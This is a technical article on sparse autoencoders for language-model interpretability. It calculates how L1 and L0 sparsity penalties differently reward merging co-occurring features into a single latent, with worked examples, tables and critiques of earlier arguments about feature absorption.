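# How L1 and L0 sparsity penalties differently reward merging co-occurring features into one latent

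## Sparse autoencoders, their sparsity penalties and what merging means

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. It learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each snapshot of the larger network's activity as a sum of a few of them. The training objective rewards accurate rebuilding and applies a sparsity penalty to the directions in use. Two common forms are the L1 penalty, which grows with the total amount of activation, and the L0 penalty, which grows with the number of active directions.

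Neither penalty measures whether the autoencoder's learned directions match the concepts the larger network uses. If two concepts often occur together, an autoencoder can lower its penalty by learning a single direction for both, and anyone who treats its directions as a list of the network's concepts will then be misled. Researchers have mostly attributed this merging to "the sparsity penalty" in general, although L1 and L0 reward it by different amounts.

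### Features, latents and the loss

For every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers called an activation. An activation is a vector in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. Much interpretability research relies on the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions in this space. A feature is a direction that the network uses for one concept, and its strength is the size of its contribution to an activation when the concept is present. In synthetic data, the features are the directions that the experimenter used to construct the activations.

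Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, add a second hypothesis, superposition: a network can hold more features than it has dimensions, because a high-dimensional space has room for a great many directions that are almost perpendicular. This works only if few features are present at a time, since otherwise they would interfere. The autoencoder therefore needs more directions than the space has dimensions, and it should use few of them on any one input. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 directions on a layer of only 512 neurons. They wrote the activation $x$ as

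$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant offset, each $d_i$ is a learned direction and each $f_i(x)$ is a number, zero or positive, that gives the amount of that direction in $x$.

One hidden unit of the autoencoder supplies one term of the sum. This unit is a latent. (Many papers call the latents themselves "features", which makes it hard even to ask whether a latent matches a feature.) A latent has two halves. Its encoder decides whether and how strongly it fires:

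$$f_i(x) = \max\bigl(0,\; w_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\bigr)$$

The weights $w_i$ measure how far the activation points in some direction, the bias $c_i$ shifts the result, and the maximum, known as a ReLU, turns negative values into zero. The latent then adds its decoder direction $d_i$ to the reconstruction in proportion to $f_i(x)$. The encoder weights can differ from the decoder direction. Bricken and colleagues decided against a tied encoder, which must use the same directions as the decoder, after finding that latents with similar decoder directions had learned encoder weights tilted away from each other, which helped to tell similar inputs apart. Separate encoder weights matter for merging because a latent for a pair of features is of little use unless the latents for the two individual features can stay off when it fires.

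Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise a loss, averaged over a large set of activations:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, the first term is its squared error, $S$ measures how far the explanation is from sparse, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the loss penalizes using latents.

### The L1 and L0 penalties

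Under the L1 penalty, $S$ is the sum of the activations, $\sum_i f_i(x)$. Under the L0 penalty, $S$ is the number of latents with $f_i(x) > 0$. If an input activates two latents at 3 and 1, the L1 penalty is $4\lambda$ and the L0 penalty is $2\lambda$. Doubling both activations doubles the L1 penalty but doesn't change the L0 penalty.

L0 is closer than L1 to what people mean by "a few directions", but the early autoencoders used L1 because it works with gradient descent. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. Lowering an activation from 0.80 to 0.79 reduces the L1 penalty by $0.01\lambda$, which gives gradient descent a slope to follow. The L0 penalty stays at $\lambda$ until the activation reaches zero, then drops in one step, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the step, where it is undefined. Rajamanoharan, Conmy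 and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore trained with an L1 penalty and used L0 only to evaluate the result. In evaluation, "the L0 of an autoencoder" means the average number of latents active per input. It was below 300 for the three autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest of which had about 34 million latents.

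The L1 penalty, used as a substitute for L0, also shrinks activations. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues illustrate this with an autoencoder of one latent, a feature of strength 1 and $\lambda = 1$. The loss at activation $f$ is $(1-f)^2 + f$, which is smallest at $f = 1/2$, so the latent activates at half the feature's true strength even though the autoencoder could have reconstructed the input exactly. An L0 penalty is the same for any nonzero activation, so once the latent is on, only the reconstruction error depends on $f$, and the best value is 1.

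Training directly on L0 became practical when Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent a threshold below which it stays off and estimated how the average loss over many inputs changes with that threshold. The average changes smoothly even though the loss on a single input jumps. Both penalties remain in use. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses L0 with such thresholds for the Qwen3 models. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025), which trains an adapter to steer a model through sparse features, calls L1 a convenient proxy for L0, but its own L0 version did no better within a limited tuning budget.

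For several years, researchers commonly trained sparse autoencoders with an L1 penalty but reported L0, the number of active latents. An argument about that count could therefore easily be mistaken for one about L1.

### Why the decoder needs a fixed length

As written so far, the L1 penalty can shrink without the explanation becoming any sparser. A latent contributes $f_i d_i$ to the reconstruction, but the penalty applies only to $f_i$. For example, a latent with a direction of length 1 and an activation of 2 contributes a vector of length 2 and has a penalty of $2\lambda$. Stretching the direction to length 100 and shrinking the activation to 0.02 leaves the contribution and the reconstruction error unchanged but reduces the penalty to $0.02\lambda$. Further stretching can bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero. This rescaling doesn't affect the L0 penalty, which counts a latent active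 at 0.02 the same as one active at 2.

Bricken and colleagues closed the loophole by holding every decoder direction at length 1, which gives a unit-norm decoder. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary and multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction:

$$S(f(x)) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

In the example, the L1 penalty is then $2\lambda$ both before and after the stretching. The two fixes give the same penalty for any given explanation, because in both it is the total length of the vectors that the active latents contribute.

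Any comparison of L1 penalties depends on this rule. The natural direction for a pair of features is the sum of their two vectors, and the sum of two perpendicular vectors is longer than either one. If the pair's latent can keep that extra length without being penalized for it, the L1 penalty for merging looks smaller than it is.

### Separate and merged dictionaries

An autoencoder's dictionary is its set of decoder directions. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo et al., 2024) uses a standard example from Chris Olah, in which each input combines a colour with a shape. Suppose the network has one feature for "red" and one for "triangle", with directions $r$ and $t$. A separate dictionary has one latent for each feature and represents a red triangle by activating both. A merged dictionary contains at least one composite latent, whose direction is a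 weighted sum of two or more feature directions. Here that would be a "red triangle" latent with a direction proportional to $r + t$, which can by itself represent a red triangle. The merged dictionary may still have one latent for red and another for triangle, to represent red squares and blue triangles.

Both dictionaries can reconstruct a red triangle perfectly, so they can have the same reconstruction error on that input, but they need different numbers of latents. Olah's example has five colours and three shapes, which takes eight latents with one per feature or fifteen with one per combination. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, use three colours and three shapes, which takes six latents or nine. They expect the composite version mainly in large autoencoders, which have latents to spare.

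A trained direction never equals $r + t$ exactly, so an experimenter needs a tolerance. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, counts a latent as merging two features if it meets two conditions. Its unit-length direction must lie within 0.05 of a weighted sum of the two features, with both weights at least 0.1, and its cosine similarity to each feature alone must be at most 0.9. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The second condition excludes latents that are mostly one feature with a little of the other mixed in.

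The case for merging two features depends on how they co-occur. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) uses $P_1$ for the probability that the first feature is present without the second, $P_2$ for the probability that the second is present without the first, and $P_{12}$ for the probability that both are present.

If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are both zero, the features always fire together, and it is doubtful that there are two features to recover. Anders and colleagues concede that when every input in their data is a pair, the pairs are arguably the natural units, and the features the experimenter called true matter less.

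If all three probabilities are above zero, the features sometimes fire together and sometimes alone. This is the usual case, and it includes statistically independent features that fire together by chance. A composite latent helps only on inputs where both features fire, so the dictionary still needs a way to represent each one alone.

In the remaining case, $P_2 = 0$ and the other two are positive, so the second feature never appears without the first, as "dog" never appears without "animal". In absorption, the specific feature's latent also represents the general feature, and the general feature's latent does not fire when the specific feature is present. Plascencia, summarising earlier work by Chanin and colleagues, describes the result as a "dog" latent that also adds the animal direction and an "animal" latent that fires on every animal except dogs.

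### Till's argument and what it leaves open

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues already suspected that the L1 penalty might be pushing their autoencoders too far towards sparsity. The autoencoders contained hundreds of latents for the word "the", including one for "the" in physics writing and another for "the" in mathematics. One latent for the word and one for each subject would have been more intuitive. But they also gave a reason to think that the language model itself might use a direction for "the" in physics. Adding "words that follow *the*" to "words common in physics" gives a less precise prediction of the next word than a direction specific to the combination. If the model does use such a direction, "the in physics" is a feature in its own right, and its latent is not a merger of two features.

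Demian Till (2024) gives an argument for this suspicion in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*. Till's example has three features and an autoencoder with three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common, and when they occur together, their strengths are roughly proportional. If each feature has its own latent, an input with features 1 and 2 activates two latents. If one latent instead covers the pair, and the other two fire only when feature 1 or feature 2 occurs without the other, the same input activates one latent. Till concludes that the L1 term can favour the second arrangement, even though it leaves the third feature without a latent, if that feature is rare enough.

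One reader of the post asked for encoder biases that would achieve the lower L1 loss, and another supplied a small example. Feature A is at $(0, 1)$ and feature B is at $(1, 0)$, both with strength 1. A latent with encoder weights $(-1, 1)$ fires only when A is present without B, because B cancels A when both are present. Weights $(1, -1)$ do the same for B. A latent with weights $(1, 1)$ and a bias of $-1$ fires only when both are present. Each of the three possible inputs then activates exactly one latent, at a value of 1.

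The example shows that an encoder can do what Till's argument requires, at least at fixed strengths, but it overstates how much merging reduces the L1 penalty. To rebuild the input $(1, 1)$ from an activation of 1, the pair's latent needs the decoder direction $(1, 1)$, which is longer than a unit-norm decoder allows. Rescaling the direction to length 1 requires an activation above 1, which raises the L1 penalty. The example does prove the reduction under L0, because the number of active latents is still one after rescaling.

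Till's post also names the L1 penalty as the cause of merging, but it only shows that merging reduces the number of active latents, which is what an L0 penalty penalizes. Later work repeats this reasoning in much the same form. Anders and colleagues restate it as a claim that one latent for a common pair gives a lower L1 term than two. Leask and colleagues refer to "the sparsity penalty" without saying which, and also explain merging by saying that one latent activates where there would have been two. The conclusion may well be right for L1 too, but counting active latents isn't enough to establish it. Going from two active latents to one reduces an L0 penalty by $\lambda$ however faint one of the features is, whereas the reduction under L1 depends on the features' strengths.

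Another commenter on Till's post considered the extreme case, in which an autoencoder of unlimited width gives every possible input its own latent. It could reach perfect reconstruction and perfect sparsity under both L0 and L1 while discarding all the structure in the data. Till doubted that a single layer of latents could do this, because a latent built for one input would also fire on nearby inputs. Even so, the case shows that a low sparsity penalty is not by itself evidence that an autoencoder has found the features.

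A lower penalty is also only an incentive to merge, and Plascencia's results suggest that trained autoencoders do not necessarily reach the optimum at which merging is favorable. The first step is still to work out the incentive, which can be calculated exactly for simple cases. The calculation shows how much merging reduces the penalty under L1 and under L0, and for which patterns of co-occurrence and strength it reduces the penalty at all.

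## The cost of one latent against two when features fire in fixed proportion

The incentive is easiest to calculate for inputs on which two features appear together with strengths in a constant ratio. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the feature directions, each of length 1, with cosine similarity $r$, and let $a$ and $b$ be their strengths. Leaving out the constant offset, the input is

$$x = a\,u_1 + b\,u_2$$

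If one input has strengths 1 and 2, another can have strengths 3 and 6 but not 2 and 1. These inputs all lie on one ray from the origin, so a single latent pointing along that ray can reconstruct them all. Till made roughly the same assumption. The next section gives the longer calculation needed when strengths vary independently and features also fire alone.

A separate dictionary and a merged one can both reconstruct $x$ exactly, so we can start by comparing only their penalties. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) justifies this for L0. Dividing the whole loss by $\lambda$ leaves the best solution unchanged but gives the reconstruction error a weight of $1/\lambda$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, that weight grows without bound, and training amounts to finding the fewest active latents that reconstruct every input exactly. With an L1 penalty, the same division shows that training amounts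 to finding the smallest total activation that does so. Real values of $\lambda$ are larger than zero, which this section corrects for later.

### The two costs

With separate latents, the activations are $a$ and $b$. Leaving out the weight $\lambda$, the L1 cost is $a + b$ and the L0 cost is 2. (If the features aren't perpendicular, each one also contributes to the input's projection on the other, so the encoder has to correct for the overlap. Encoder weights of $(u_1 - r u_2)/(1 - r^2)$ recover exactly $a$.)

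With one composite latent and a unit-norm decoder, the latent's direction is $x$ divided by its own length, and its activation has to equal that length. Expanding the square gives

$$\lVert a u_1 + b u_2 \rVert = \sqrt{a^2 + b^2 + 2abr}$$

This is the L1 cost of the composite latent. Its L0 cost is 1.

Suppose two perpendicular features have strengths 3 and 4. Separate latents correspond to the two shorter sides of a right triangle, so their L1 penalty is 3 + 4 = 7 and their L0 penalty is 2. The merged latent corresponds to the hypotenuse, so its L1 penalty is 5 and its L0 penalty is 1. Merging never raises the L1 penalty here, because one side of a triangle can't be longer than the other two combined (the triangle inequality). The L1 penalties are equal only when the features point the same way.

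The table gives the costs for several angles and strengths.

| Strengths $a$, $b$ | Cosine $r$ | L1 cost, separate | L1 cost, merged | L1 saving | L0 saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.414 | 29% | 50% |
| 1, 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.732 | 13% | 50% |
| 1, 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.949 | 3% | 50% |
| 1, 1 | −0.5 | 2 | 1.000 | 50% | 50% |
| 1, 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.118 | 25% | 50% |
| 1, 0.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.005 | 9% | 50% |

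So merging a pair that fires in fixed proportion does lower the L1 penalty, as Till concludes, but counting active latents misstates the size of the reduction. For a perpendicular pair of equal strength, merging halves the count but lowers the total activation by 29%.

### Angle and strength

For two features of equal strength at an angle $\theta$, merging them into one latent reduces the L1 penalty by a fraction $1 - \cos(\theta/2)$. This saving is zero for parallel features, 29% at a right angle and 50% at 120 degrees. Past 120 degrees it exceeds the 50% saving under L0, because the two features largely cancel and their sum is short.

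Such wide angles should be unusual under superposition, which keeps most pairs of features close to perpendicular. One toy experiment in *Broken Latents* packed 20 features into 19 dimensions, which forced cosine similarities of about ±0.05. At that overlap, merging an equal pair saves between 28% and 31% of the L1 penalty, close to the saving for perpendicular features. The angle matters more for pairs that a network has placed close together, perhaps because their meanings are related. Merging these pairs reduces the L1 penalty very little, but reduces the L0 penalty as much as it would at any other angle.

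When two features differ in strength, as in the last row of the table, the saving from merging can be compared with the pair's total L1 penalty or with the weak feature's contribution to it. Merging a feature of strength 0.1 into one of strength 1 saves 0.095, which is only 9% of the pair's total. But it cuts the weak feature's contribution by 95%, from 0.1 with its own latent to 0.005 as part of the composite, because in the triangle a very short side at right angles to a long one barely lengthens the hypotenuse.

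For perpendicular features, the L1 saving from merging is always smaller than the weaker feature's strength, because the hypotenuse is longer than either of the other sides. Merging in a weak feature therefore reduces the L1 penalty only slightly. Under L0, a weak feature's latent adds as much to the penalty as any other latent, and merging removes that whole amount. If an autoencoder has a limited number of latents available for composites, L1 should favour pairs in which both features are strong, whereas L0 rewards merging a strong pair no more than merging an equally frequent pair with one weak member, at least when reconstruction must be exact.

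### More than two features

The same calculation applies to any number of features. If $n$ perpendicular features with strengths $a_1, \dots, a_n$ fire in fixed proportion, merging them into one latent lowers the L0 penalty from $n$ to 1 and the L1 penalty from the sum of the strengths to the square root of the sum of their squares. If every strength is 1, the L1 penalty falls from $n$ to $\sqrt{n}$.

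Merging four features into one latent reduces the L1 penalty by 50% and the L0 penalty by 75%, the widest gap for any number of features. The reductions are 67% and 89% for nine features, and 90% and 99% for a hundred, so the choice of penalty makes little proportional difference for very large composites.

L1 also rewards each further merger more than the one before. The second feature in a composite adds 0.414 to the L1 penalty, the fourth adds 0.268 and the hundredth adds 0.050, whereas a separate latent would add 1 each time. Under L0, every feature after the first adds nothing. Even so, neither penalty should drive an autoencoder to merge everything, because the condition for merging gets harder to meet as $n$ grows. A hundred features would have to appear together with their strengths in the same ratio every time.

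### Partial merging

A composite latent doesn't have to take over the whole of a feature. It can carry a share $\alpha$ of the first feature along with all of the second, while the first feature's own latent supplies the rest. For perpendicular features the L1 cost is then

$$(1-\alpha)\,a + \sqrt{\alpha^2 a^2 + b^2}$$

The L1 penalty falls as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. With both strengths equal to 1, a half-merged arrangement has a penalty of 1.618, 65% of the way from 2 (unmerged) to 1.414 (fully merged). The penalty falls fastest at first, because the first feature's own latent falls by $\alpha a$ while the composite hardly grows, just as a short side barely lengthens the hypotenuse of a right triangle. The L0 penalty stays at 2 for every $\alpha$ below 1, because both latents are still active, and drops to 1 only when the merger is complete.

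When gradient descent starts from a correct dictionary with a separate latent for each feature, the L1 penalty has a gradient towards merging immediately. Merging reduces the L0 penalty by a larger proportion, but the exact L0 penalty stays constant until the first feature's latent switches off, so it gives no gradient towards merging before then unless the training method smooths the penalty.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, prove the L1 half of this as a lemma, using the Minkowski inequality (a general form of the triangle inequality). They show that the total L1 cost over a batch is strictly lower for every $\alpha$ above zero, and that the number of active latents falls from 2 to 1 at $\alpha = 1$. The lemma is correct for features in fixed proportion, but they present it as a general explanation of why L1 and TopK, a method that fixes the number of active latents, both favour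 absorption. Their costs require a composite latent that points along $\alpha a u_1 + b u_2$ on every input, and one decoder direction can do this only if the ratio of $a$ to $b$ never changes. (Their formula for the composite direction leaves out the strengths and doesn't produce the activations that their proof uses.) The general claim needs an argument about what happens when the proportion varies.

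Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, the paper that named absorption, give an earlier proof for features of strength 1. When both features are present, they find that the L1 cost is $2 - \delta$, where $\delta$ is the share of the general feature that the specific feature's latent has absorbed. Full absorption would then lower the cost from 2 to 1. However, the absorbing latent in the proof has the decoder direction $u_2 + \delta u_1$, whose length is $\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, and the proof has no rule against the extra length. With a unit-norm decoder the cost is

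$$1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

which falls from 2 to 1.414. The conclusion survives, since this expression also decreases all the way to $\delta = 1$. The saving is 0.586 instead of 1, so the proof overstates it by about 70%. With strengths of 1 and no limit on the decoder's length, the L1 cost of the merged pair comes out equal to its L0 cost, and this hides exactly the difference between the two penalties. The small example in the comments on Till's post had the same flaw. *Broken Latents*, a follow-up to the absorption paper, puts the L1 result more safely: when its combination latent fires alone, the L1 cost is less than the sum of the features' magnitudes.

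### Penalties between L1 and L0

L1 and L0 are two members of one family. Let the penalty be the sum of the activations raised to a power $p$:

$$S_p = \sum_i f_i(x)^p$$

At $p = 1$, the sum of activations raised to $p$ is the L1 penalty. As $p$ approaches zero, every positive activation raised to $p$ approaches 1, so the sum approaches the number of active latents, which is L0. For two perpendicular features, each with strength 1, the penalty is 2 with separate latents and $2^{p/2}$ with one merged latent. Merging therefore reduces the penalty by 29% at $p = 1$, 41% at $p = 0.5$, 46% at $p = 0.2$ and 50% in the limit as $p$ approaches zero.

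Lower powers also make the percentage reduction in penalty from merging less sensitive to the features' relative strengths. For strengths 1 and 0.1, merging reduces the penalty by 9% at $p = 1$. At $p = 0.2$ it reduces the penalty by 39%, because 0.1 raised to the power 0.2 is 0.63, so a separate latent for the weaker feature adds nearly two thirds as much penalty as the stronger feature's latent.

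Raising $p$ to 2 removes the incentive to merge perpendicular features. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of the merged vector equals the sum of the two squared strengths, so the penalty is the same either way. Above 2, merging is penalised more than keeping the features apart. But raising $p$ isn't a usable remedy, because any power above 1 rewards spreading one feature over several identical latents, so the penalty would no longer favour sparse explanations. At $p = 2$, two copies active at 0.5 incur a total penalty of 0.5, while one latent active at 1 incurs a penalty of 1.

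Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, introduced p-annealing, which starts training with an L1 penalty ($p = 1$) and gradually lowers $p$ to 0.2, closer to L0. They wanted the sparser solutions that low powers favour, but found in early experiments that training with a low power was more likely to get stuck in a poor local optimum. Starting with L1 brings the autoencoder near a good solution before the power is lowered. They tested the method on models trained to play chess and Othello, where it performed about as well as gated autoencoders, which need more computation. *Aligned Training* (2026) combines p-annealing with its own method on the small language model Pythia 160M.

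Karvonen and colleagues also had to change the weight $\lambda$ as $p$ fell. An activation of 0.1 contributes 0.1 to the penalty at $p = 1$ and 0.63 at $p = 0.2$, so a weight that suits the end of training is far too weak at the start. At each change of $p$ they rescaled $\lambda$ to keep the total penalty on recent batches the same, so the proportional savings above are the relevant ones for their method. By this calculation, the reward for merging an equal pair grows from 29% to 46% of that pair's penalty during training, and it grows even faster for pairs in which one feature is faint.

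### What shrinkage changes

So far both dictionaries have reconstructed the input exactly. With an L1 weight above zero, neither does, because of shrinkage. To get its size for any strength and weight, take one latent whose direction is right and whose correct activation is $g$. At activation $f$ the loss is

$$(g - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

The slope of the loss with respect to $f$ is $-2(g - f) + \lambda$, which is zero at $f = g - \lambda/2$. The latent's activation is therefore $\lambda/2$ too low when $g$ is at least $\lambda/2$, and the latent stays off when $g is smaller. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) traces this shrinkage to the Lasso, an older regression method that also uses an L1 penalty. At the best activation, the error is $\lambda^2/4$ and the penalty is $\lambda g - \lambda^2/2$, so the total loss is $\lambda g - \lambda^2/4$.

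For two perpendicular features the errors simply add, so the lowest possible losses are

$$\text{separate:}\quad \lambda(a+b) - \frac{\lambda^2}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{merged:}\quad \lambda\sqrt{a^2+b^2} - \frac{\lambda^2}{4}$$

Shrinkage reduces the advantage of merging by $\lambda^2/4$. Shrinking a latent's activation adds a little error but lowers the penalty by more, which reduces the loss by $\lambda^2/4$ for each active latent. Two latents get this reduction twice, and a composite gets it once. The effect is small when $\lambda$ is small. With strengths of 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.195 for two latents and 0.139 for a composite, a reduction of 29% as before. At $\lambda = 1$, the losses are 1.5 and 1.164, a reduction of 22%.

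Shrinkage can't reverse the preference for merging, though. The separate dictionary keeps both latents active only while $\lambda$ is less than twice the weaker strength $b$. Within that range, merging saves at least $0.586\lambda b$ before shrinkage, and shrinkage reduces that saving by less than $\lambda b/2$.

A larger weight switches off the weaker feature's latent, so the separate dictionary leaves that feature out of the reconstruction, which adds an error of $b^2$. A composite latent can still include it. With strengths of 1 and 0.1 and $\lambda = 0.5$, the separate dictionary's best loss is 0.4475 without the weak feature, and the merged dictionary's is 0.4400 with it. The difference is tiny, but under L1 a faint feature may be reconstructed only as part of a composite.

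L0 causes no shrinkage, but it has a similar cutoff. If $b^2$ is less than the L0 weight, the separate dictionary achieves a lower loss by leaving the weak feature out than by activating a latent for it. Merging then saves $b^2$ instead of the full weight. The 50% figure in the table's last column, which doesn't depend on how weak the feature is, therefore applies only when $b^2$ is at least the L0 weight.

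*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* derived the constant shortfall for a single feature and tested it on Pythia-70m, a small language model. In five of the model's six layers, reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the inputs. The post then removed the penalty and let the latents' scales and decoder directions readjust, while keeping fixed which latents fired. If the shortfall is constant, the amount added back shouldn't depend on how strongly a latent fires, and in the layer examined most closely its correlation with (log) strength was only −0.08. That correlation rose to 0.38 after controlling for how often latents fire. The amount added back shouldn't depend on firing frequency either, but its correlation with frequency was 0.57, and the post gives no explanation. The formula looks like a fair first approximation for real autoencoders, but it and the two-feature losses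 built on it leave out the effect of frequency. Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed gated autoencoders to remove the shortfall.

### Why the weights can't be compared directly

The savings above are percentages of each penalty's own total. Comparing how strongly the two penalties favour merging at the same value of $\lambda$, say 0.1, is meaningless because the L1 and L0 weights are in different units.

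Reconstruction error is a squared length, the L1 penalty is a length, and the L0 penalty is a count. For the terms to add up, the L1 weight must have units of length and the L0 weight units of squared length. If both weights are 0.1 and two perpendicular features each have strength 1, merging lowers the L1 loss by about 0.059 (ignoring shrinkage) and the L0 loss by 0.1. Multiplying every activation in the dataset by 10 changes nothing about the network, but merging then lowers the L1 loss by 0.59 and the L0 loss still by 0.1, so L1 now rewards merging more than L0 does. Keeping the same solutions after the rescaling would require multiplying the L1 weight by 10 and the L0 weight by 100.

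Papers also define the error differently, so two L1 weights may not be comparable. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* writes its loss with the squared error divided by the number of dimensions, which is 512 for Pythia-70m, so its L1 weight of 0.002 is equivalent to about 1.02 in a loss that doesn't divide. Karvonen and colleagues write their baseline loss with an unsquared error.

A fair comparison instead tunes each method until the trained autoencoders match on some measure, usually average L0 or reconstruction error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained at many penalty weights and compared reconstruction quality across the resulting range of L0 values. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which studies a model trained on Othello games, found that eight types of autoencoder had average L0 values from 32.5 to 1808 at their default settings. The study therefore set a common target of about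 219 and picked the version of each type that came closest. Matching L0 is even more important in an experiment on merging, because *Sparse but Wrong* found that autoencoders mix correlated features when their L0 is too low or too high. Without it, a difference in merging between an L1 autoencoder and an L0-trained one could come entirely from their different L0 values.

When two autoencoders are matched on L0, the one that merges more can fit more features into each explanation, because merging lowers L0. Matching on reconstruction error puts L1 at a disadvantage, because shrinkage adds an error of about $\lambda^2/4$ for every active latent even if the dictionary is perfect. Rescaling each latent after training, without changing when it fires, partly corrects this shrinkage and cut the squared error by 6% in the Pythia-70m experiments.

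## The cost when strengths vary or features also fire alone

The ratio of two features' strengths can vary across inputs, and either feature can appear without the other. A composite latent has only one direction, so it fits some of these inputs exactly and others partly. A partial fit still lowers the L1 penalty, but it lowers the L0 penalty only if the composite can replace both separate latents, which requires the input to lie close to the composite's direction.

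### Splitting an input between two latents

Take two perpendicular features $u_1$ and $u_2$, each with its own latent, and add a composite latent with direction $c = (u_1 + u_2)/\sqrt{2}$. If the strengths are $a$ and $b$, with $a$ the larger, the input can be written as

$$a\,u_1 + b\,u_2 = \sqrt{2}\,b\,c + (a-b)\,u_1$$

The composite latent represents all of the weaker feature (strength $b$) and an equal amount of the stronger one (strength $a$), and the stronger feature's own latent supplies the rest. The L1 penalty (leaving out its weight) is $\sqrt{2}\,b + a - b$, which is $0.586b$ less than the $a + b$ of two separate latents. With strengths 3 and 1, for example, the composite lowers L1 from 4 to 3.414. The L0 penalty is 2 in both cases.

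The composite latent lowers the L1 penalty on every input that contains both features, whatever their relative strengths. If the two strengths vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the weaker of the two averages 1/3, and the composite lowers the average L1 penalty from 1 to 0.805.

No dictionary that reconstructs these inputs exactly could lower L1 much further. The L1 penalty is the total length of the vectors that the latents contribute. Those vectors add up to the input $x$, so L1 can't be lower than $\lVert x \rVert$, whereas L0 can be as low as one active latent. In the uniform example, $\lVert x \rVert$ averages 0.765, so a single composite achieves 83% of the largest possible reduction in L1.

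In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, Till expects an autoencoder with spare latents to learn several composites of the same pair, each for a different proportion of the two features. L1 rewards this only weakly. With latents at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the L1 penalty for a pair is at most 8% above its floor. Adding composites at 22.5 and 67.5 degrees lowers that maximum to 2%.

### When the composite is close enough for L0

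If reconstruction must be exact, a composite lowers L0 only on inputs that lie exactly along its direction. When strengths vary continuously and independently, such inputs have probability zero, so no finite number of composites lowers the expected L0.

A positive L0 weight, $\lambda_0$, leaves some room for error. The composite's best activation when it fires alone is $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves a squared error of $(a-b)^2/2$. Its loss is then $(a-b)^2/2 + \lambda_0$, compared with $2\lambda_0$ for two latents and no error. The composite alone is better when

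$$\frac{(a-b)^2}{2} < \lambda_0$$

At $\lambda_0 = 0.01$ the strengths may differ by up to 0.14. Strengths of 1 and 0.9 pass, and strengths of 1 and 0.8 do not. (If the weaker feature is faint, a third option is to leave it out, at an error of $b^2$. The composite beats that option only if $a$ is less than $2.41b$.)

With independent uniform strengths and this weight, about a quarter of all pairs are close enough. The composite lowers the average L0 loss on pairs by about 9% and their average L1 penalty by 20%. The saving is now larger under L1, whereas for equal features in fixed proportion it was larger under L0 (50%, compared with 29% under L1). A smaller $\lambda_0$ shrinks the L0 saving towards zero.

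L0 also gives more reason than L1 to learn many composites of one pair. Each composite lowers the loss only for inputs within a distance $\sqrt{\lambda_0}$ of its direction. At $\lambda_0 = 0.01$, seven composites and the two separate latents would cover every input from the pair up to a total length of 1. An L0-trained autoencoder with many spare latents could therefore lower its loss by learning a composite for each narrow range of proportions in a common pair, and someone inspecting the latents might mistake these composites for seven different concepts.

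### Four latents for four features

So far, the composite has been added to a complete set of separate latents. An autoencoder with no spare latents can include a composite only by leaving out a separate latent.

In a simple example, four features lie in a plane as two opposite pairs, one pointing east and west and the other north and south. The pairs could stand for two colours and two shapes, with the colours opposite each other because no object has both. An input contains one feature from each pair with probability $1-p$, and only one feature in total with probability $p$. (Here $p$ is a probability, not the power from the previous section.) The autoencoder's four latents can lie on the axes, one for each feature, or on the diagonals, one for each combination.

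Both arrangements can reconstruct every input exactly. The diagonals represent a lone eastward feature of strength 1 as 0.707 of north-east plus 0.707 of south-east. The table gives the average penalties, first with every strength equal to 1 and then with each strength drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

| Input | L1, axes | L1, diagonals | L0, axes | L0, diagonals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
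| One from each pair, strengths 1 | 2 | 1.414 | 2 | 1 |
| One feature alone, strength 1 | 1 | 1.414 | 1 | 2 |
| One from each pair, strengths vary | 1 | 0.943 | 2 | 2 |
| One feature alone, strength varies | 0.5 | 0.707 | 1 | 2 |

With fixed strengths, the average L1 penalty is $2-p$ on the axes and 1.414 on the diagonals, so it is lower on the diagonals when $p$ is below 0.586. The average L0 penalty is $2-p$ on the axes and $1+p$ on the diagonals, so it is lower on the diagonals when $p$ is below 0.5. Switching from the axes to the diagonals reduces L0 more than L1 when the features appear together. But when a feature appears alone, the switch doubles L0 and raises L1 by only 41%.

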